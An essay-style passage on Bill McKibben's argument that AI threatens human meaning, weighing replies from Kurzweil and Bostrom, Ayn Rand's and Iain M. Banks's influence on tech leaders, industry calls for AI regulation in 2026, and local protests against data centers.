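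Illness is also a problem for the premise about limits. A critical review of *Enough* in Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that McKibben accepts that biomedical science might someday cure cancers and spare children from congenital disease. The reviewer also argued that people found "different, better meanings" when science replaced the belief in spirits in rocks and trees.

Curing malaria removes a limit, and hardly anyone thinks it makes life emptier, so McKibben needs to say which limits matter. The most promising distinction is between limits that stop people from doing things and limits that make an activity what it is. Malaria keeps a child out of school, whereas the height of Everest is the reason people climb it. This distinction would let him welcome most of medicine and still defend the cartoonist's struggle with a blank page. It does not settle the case of death, which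 cuts every activity short but may also help make a human life what it is. McKibben told Heim that people who had worked out how never to die "wouldn't be human in the sense that we've known it".

### What Kurzweil and Bostrom say in reply

Kurzweil takes the opposite view of death. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he writes that when someone we love dies, the parts of the brain we used to enjoy their company produce only emptiness and pain. He says death takes away "all the things that in my view give life meaning", by which he means creative work, love and shared jokes. He also asks why anyone would choose to die.

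Most people who are not in great pain would choose to live another day, but that doesn't show that an endless life would stay meaningful, because each choice concerns only one more day. In his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, a story about a woman who has lived for more than three hundred years, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person would eventually run out of desires that gave her a reason to go on. Nobody has lived long enough to test this. Kurzweil is more persuasive about ordinary deaths, which nearly always come while people still have plenty they want to do.

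Kurzweil's other reply is that AI won't replace anyone, because people will merge with it. He writes that it "will become an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. His own figures make this less reassuring. He expects the nonbiological parts of people's minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts, and then millions of times by 2045. The brain a person was born with would then do perhaps a millionth of the thinking. That may still be an extension, but McKibben could fairly call it gradual replacement.

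Bostrom takes the worry more seriously, although he is a transhumanist too. In *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024), he supposes that AI has gone well and asks what would be left for people to do. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs, from deep redundancy, in which leisure also loses much of its point. People have less reason to go to the gym if a pill makes them just as fit, or to practice a skill if they can get the same results without it. Bostrom develops McKibben's second step more thoroughly than McKibben does.

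Bostrom then argues that pleasure, rich experience and activities that people do for their own sake would survive. People could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get the ball into the hole with a club. And some tasks would still need a particular person, because others want that person to do them or because a tradition requires it. The forged cartoons fit this last idea, since readers who care that Emily Flake drew something can't get what they want from a machine, however funny the drawing is. Bostrom's account is a good answer to the claim that AI would leave life with no meaning at all, but a weaker one to the claim that life would have less. Golfers can quit whenever they like without leaving anyone worse off, so a self-imposed purpose may not hold people as firmly as a need does.

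McKibben's remedy is less precise than his complaint. The summary of his essay, which Common Dreams reprinted as *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning*, is that technology must be "set in service to humanity" or else "put in a box and contained, if that is still possible". Chess players have done something like the first by training with programs but banning them from tournaments. This works because players accept the authority of tournament organizers, and nobody has that kind of authority over making cartoons or proving theorems.

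## Ayn Rand, Silicon Valley and who decides about AI

Nobody has the authority to decide on the public's behalf how far AI should go. In *Falter*, McKibben traces this partly to the novelist Ayn Rand, whose admirers include politicians, oil executives and founders of technology companies.

### Objectivism and techno-libertarianism

Rand grew up in Russia, moved to the United States at 21 and became famous for two novels, *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). In *Ayn Rand and the Posthuman*, Murnane (2018) summarizes Objectivism, the philosophy Rand developed from her fiction. Rand believed that reality doesn't depend on what anyone thinks and that reason can discover it. She held that every person is an end in himself, so the rational pursuit of one's own goals is a virtue and altruism is a vice. She also believed that capitalism without government interference is the only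 economic system fit for free minds.

In *Atlas Shrugged*, inventors and industrialists tired of taxes and regulation go on strike, and the American economy collapses without them. They retreat to a hidden valley in Colorado, where they pay each other for everything and the word "give" is forbidden. As they prepare to return, a judge among them adds a clause to the Constitution that forbids Congress to limit "the freedom of production and trade".

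Techno-libertarianism is a narrower belief, that technologists should be free to build and sell with little government restraint. A founder can hold it without any opinion about altruism, or simply because regulations cost money, so a founder's dislike of regulation may not come from Rand. The scholar Lisa Duggan writes in Dissent's *Ayn Rand and the Cruel Heart of Neoliberalism* that Rand dismissed libertarians in the 1970s as right-wing "hippies" who lacked philosophical discipline, although many of them had come to politics through her novels.

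### What McKibben claims

McKibben begins with the spread of "a systematic idea" that government was bad and that productive people needed to escape it, in a passage that Foster quotes from page 103 of *Falter*. He compares the idea's power to that of Leninism. The Irish Times' *'We are deeper in the hole'* quotes him as saying that Rand, the idea's author, "might as well have written in crayon", but he adds that people don't have to be right to be influential. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher brought the idea into government in the 1980s. According to KCRW, McKibben also conceded in a 2019 interview that Bill Clinton had led the Democrats to accept it too.

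He argues that two groups of rich people came to share this outlook. He told The Intercept that the Silicon Valley figures with the most extreme hopes for AI and gene editing are "essentially hip versions of the Koch brothers", the industrialists who paid for much of the opposition to climate policy. He told Sierra that, because of this shared belief, the most powerful people on the planet think they may make enormous changes "without asking the rest of us". AI therefore advances without public consent, and because of what McKibben calls leverage, the beliefs of a few Americans can affect everyone else.

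McKibben's claim that a small group is deciding about AI for everybody needs different evidence from his claim that Rand helps to explain why. The first could be true even if nobody in the group had ever read *Atlas Shrugged*.

### Who admired Rand

The best evidence of Rand's influence concerns politicians and officials. Alan Greenspan belonged to her circle and contributed to one of her books before he ran the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. Paul Ryan, later Speaker of the House, said in 2005 that if he had to credit one thinker for his decision to enter public service, it would be Rand. Rex Tillerson, who ran Exxon before he became Donald Trump's first secretary of state, has named *Atlas Shrugged* as his favorite book. The Irish Times attributes a similar statement to Trump, but The Conversation's *How Ayn Rand's elitism lives on in the Trump administration* quotes him only as a "fan"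 who identifies with the hero of *The Fountainhead*.

Among technology founders, Jimmy Wales declares his allegiance to Rand most clearly, calling himself "very much an Objectivist to the core". Yet he co-founded Wikipedia, which volunteers write and anyone can read for free, while Rand's fictional valley forbids giving anything away.

The evidence about Steve Jobs is second-hand. His Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told Bloomberg that *Atlas Shrugged* was one of Jobs's "guides in life", but Metro Silicon Valley's *Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley* quotes him recalling this tentatively, "He was reading a lot of books, I think". Jobs died in 2011, well before the present AI boom. Travis Kalanick of Uber once used the cover of *The Fountainhead* as his Twitter picture, which shows that he liked the book or at least its image.

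Elon Musk's reverence for Rand is doubtful. A 2019 review on the blog The Literate Quilter lists him among the people in *Falter* who revere her. But when the journalist Maureen Dowd told him he came across as a Rand hero, he said only that Rand had made "some good points" and that her views were extreme.

Peter Thiel matters more for AI, since he invested early in DeepMind and was an original backer of OpenAI. Dublin Review of Books' *One Weird Guy* reports that he enthusiastically endorsed Objectivism, and quotes his statement in a 2009 essay that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". Thiel also wrote in that 2009 essay that he had turned to new technologies because they might create "a new space for freedom". This is very close to McKibben's description of a rich man who hopes to use technology to get around the voters. Murnane finds Rand's influence in a great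 many places, but thinks it would be reductive to call Thiel simply a Randian.

None of this shows that Rand changed a decision about AI. We would need an example of a founder doing something that another founder, with the same money at stake but no interest in Rand, would not have done. Kalanick attacked taxi regulations, but anybody running Uber had a reason to. In *Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley*, Crawford (2012), a founder and an Objectivist, explains Rand's appeal by saying that her philosophy and the Valley's ethos "have a lot in common". Both admire the maker with a vision. If he is right, many founders probably liked Rand because she praised people like them. Such praise can still do harm, because a founder who thinks he is a misunderstood genius may pay less attention to a regulator. But this effect is much smaller than McKibben's comparison with Leninism suggests.

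### Rand and transhumanism

Murnane makes a better case for a link between Rand and the wish to go beyond human limits. He finds throughout her work the beliefs that conquering nature expresses what is valuable about human beings and that technology extends the human will. In her novella *Anthem*, a man in a backward future society rediscovers electric light, and the ruling scholars condemn him because his invention would put the candle-makers out of work. The man describes the light's wire as part of his body, "as a vein torn from us". Murnane argues that seeing technology this way leads easily to the idea of replacing the body with something better.

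The Extropians, a libertarian group of transhumanists who wanted to overcome natural limits through "intelligent technology", drew their founding principles partly from Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek. This is evidence that Rand influenced the movement's stated aims, not just what its members liked to read.

It fits AI less well. Murnane admits that Rand thought human beings were heroic without any added machinery. Her inventor's lamp does what he wants, whereas a superintelligence would outthink him and might not obey. Rand's heroes matter because the world can't run without their minds, and a machine that could run it would make them as dispensable as the candle-makers. Murnane raises the possibility that faith in technology could end in people being superseded, but leaves the question open.

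### Symptom or cause

Foster thinks McKibben's account of Rand "patently won't do". He regards her philosophy as so crude that intelligent people could have mistaken it for profound thought only if their culture had already gone badly wrong. He therefore thinks McKibben treats her popularity as a cause of the culture's problems when it is a symptom of them.

The dates support Foster's view. *Atlas Shrugged* came out more than twenty years before Reagan took office, so the book alone can't explain why its politics triumphed when they did. According to Murnane, the novel's three best years for sales up to 2012 were 2009, 2011 and 2012, after governments had rescued the banks. People seem to turn to Rand when they are already angry at the state.

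Foster's own explanation starts from figures in *Falter*, such as the 2,617 times a day that the average person touches a phone. He sees these as signs of addiction, and argues that Silicon Valley would have no business without it. He traces the addiction to a loss of contact with the shared life that gives people meaning, and blames that loss on long-term changes including the decline of religion, mechanical work, city living and passive entertainment.

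Foster's explanation has the opposite weakness. It is so broad that it is hard to say what could count against it, and Foster himself calls it a series of "promissory notes". It also explains scrolling better than it explains AI. A craving for distraction doesn't explain why companies raced to build systems that write software, when many of the buyers are other companies. And a symptom can still cause trouble. Even if a deeper failing drew Greenspan to Rand, what he did at the Federal Reserve had consequences.

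### An Objectivist's answer

Rand's defenders deny that her powerful admirers followed her ideas. In *The Anti-Intellectuality of Donald Trump*, Ghate (2017), who writes for the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes her philosophy, argues that Rand would have condemned Trump as the kind of leader she had warned against. His colleagues say something similar about Greenspan, since Rand opposed having a central bank. They have a point about Trump, though it is convenient to disown every admirer who disappoints. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *We just might miss the 'heartless' Ayn Rand* (2017) argues that Rand's political influence ended with Trump's election, because he thinks government should steer the economy and punish particular companies.

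An Objectivist could also answer the complaint about consent with Rand's view that people consent by trading. Nobody has to buy a chatbot, and an inventor who needed everyone's permission would never invent anything.

That is a fair defense of selling software to willing customers, but not of making people who live beside a data center breathe its exhaust, much less of imposing a risk of death on everyone. Rand held that nobody may start using force against others, so an Objectivist could consistently oppose reckless AI development. She also defended copyright, so if AI companies "stole books" to train their systems, as McKibben says, they violated her principles as well as his.

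### The socialist on the billionaires' shelves

The heads of today's AI laboratories tend to praise a very different writer, Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who disliked the very rich. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) examines their fondness for Banks, whose Culture novels depict superintelligent machines called Minds looking after a society without money or compulsory work. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of Banks's kind. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considers the novels the best picture of life after human-level AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called the Culture's values "a winning strategy". The evidence for Sam Altman of OpenAI is thinner, since the paper mostly cites commentators who connect his plans with the books.

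Boucher and McAvan don't think these men are socialists. They point to Special Circumstances, a secret service in the novels that does wrong for a greater good. They think AI leaders can use the stories to present lost jobs and weakened democracy as necessary for later abundance. They connect this with accelerationism, the belief that a small elite should speed history up without waiting for the public to agree.

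This account fits what AI leaders say better than McKibben's does. They usually justify their work by its benefit to humanity, which Rand would have called altruism. McKibben could reply that they don't mean it. But the paper's account also leads to his complaint about consent, since people who expect to save everyone may feel even less need to ask permission than people who only want to be left alone.

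It shares one weakness with *Falter*, because a favorite novel proves little, whether Banks or Rand wrote it. The authors acknowledge that fiction supplies a vocabulary without strictly determining what anyone does. Pasek (2026), in *The AI-Energy-Fascism Nexus*, raises a more practical objection to this kind of criticism. Billionaires also need company boards, regulators and a tolerant public, so studying their strange beliefs tells their opponents little about where they can be stopped.

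### Builders who ask for rules

Hostility to government doesn't seem to explain the rush to build AI, because at least one of the builders has also called for restraint. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, yet he helped found OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. He may not believe his own warnings. But Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) describes Musk, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen as convinced of their own superior judgment. If that is right, Musk could sincerely think AI is dangerous unless he controls it.

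Musk's conduct fits McKibben's picture better than his opinion of Rand does, because his company xAI acted without asking the rest of us. *Hold my (warm) beer* (McKibben, 2026) quotes a Reuters investigation which found that xAI had installed 59 gas turbines for a data center project in Tennessee without securing federal clean air permits. The nearby communities are predominantly Black and already have high estimated rates of lung disease.

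In September 2026, however, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

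Sacks could be right about the effect. A large company can afford tests that would put a small competitor out of business, and the villains of *Atlas Shrugged* include businessmen who use the government in this way. But the dispute complicates McKibben's argument, because the head of a laboratory was asking for regulation and the techno-libertarian objection came from a government adviser who had written a book with Thiel in the 1990s. The ideology McKibben describes seems to explain resistance to rules better than it explains the wish to build AI.

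It hasn't always won, either. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Congress refused to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so Trump tried to block state regulation by executive order in December 2025. By March 2026, with public discontent growing before the midterm elections, he was accepting some regulation.

### Public debate and protest

In 2019 McKibben wanted the public to take part in the decision. He told Heim that genetic engineers have no special wisdom about whether to use their skills, and that a full public discussion should come first. He didn't expect discussion to be enough. At 27 he had thought people would read *The End of Nature* and change, but he told Scientific American that he now spends most of his time building movements. He noticed unease about the new technologies on both left and right, and he told The Intercept that resistance to them should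 start early, before a huge industry had grown up behind them.

Foster finds the book's remedies, solar panels and nonviolent protest, "almost comically helpless" against the dangers McKibben describes. McKibben trusts the good sense of ordinary people, but Foster thinks they are themselves addicted and cut off from what would give them that sense. A simpler problem is that solar panels do nothing about superintelligence. Climate protesters can demand them in place of coal, but opponents of AI have no comparable substitute to offer and mostly have to ask people to refuse something.

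In *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, an essay of September 15, McKibben (2026) writes that the heads of AI laboratories support a slowdown, something that has "never happened in the forty years of the climate fight". He credits the opening for a slowdown to residents who had fought data centers over the previous year and to "a few kids in the AI industry". One of them was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned and wrote publicly that things were getting out of control. A senior scientist at Anthropic backed him, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

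Coxon probably influenced the laboratories more than the residents did, since he raised the danger the laboratories were discussing and their statements followed within days. The residents mostly objected to noise, water use, land use and electricity bills. McKibben thinks they were also taking a chance to stand up to "the oligarchs", which is plausible but hard to check.

The fights over data centers gave McKibben a better link between oil and AI than Rand did. He quotes a Bloomberg forecast that American data centers will burn an extra 15 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day by 2035, more than double the forecast from the previous December. When Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania proposed limits on data centers, the state's gas producers complained. Gas and AI companies now have a common interest because one sells fuel to the other.

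The essay ends with a speech that McKibben drafted for a Democratic politician, which says that "some of the richest people on earth" have forced AI on the public. That is true for the neighbors of the Tennessee turbines. It is less true of the many people who chose to use a chatbot, although using one doesn't mean approving of everything its maker does next. Salon (2026) cites a Pew poll in which only 16 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40 percent expected it to be bad. Another 31 percent expected it to be equally good and bad, so the poll is clearer evidence of distrust than of a demand to stop AI.

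Protesters can persuade a town to refuse a data center, but the town can't judge whether the AI model it would run is safe, and the company can look for another town. The Nation reports that data centers have become so unpopular that technology leaders are pursuing long-shot plans to put them in space. Limits on AI itself would have to come from national governments, and in September McKibben thought most Democrats were still "nibbling around the edges".
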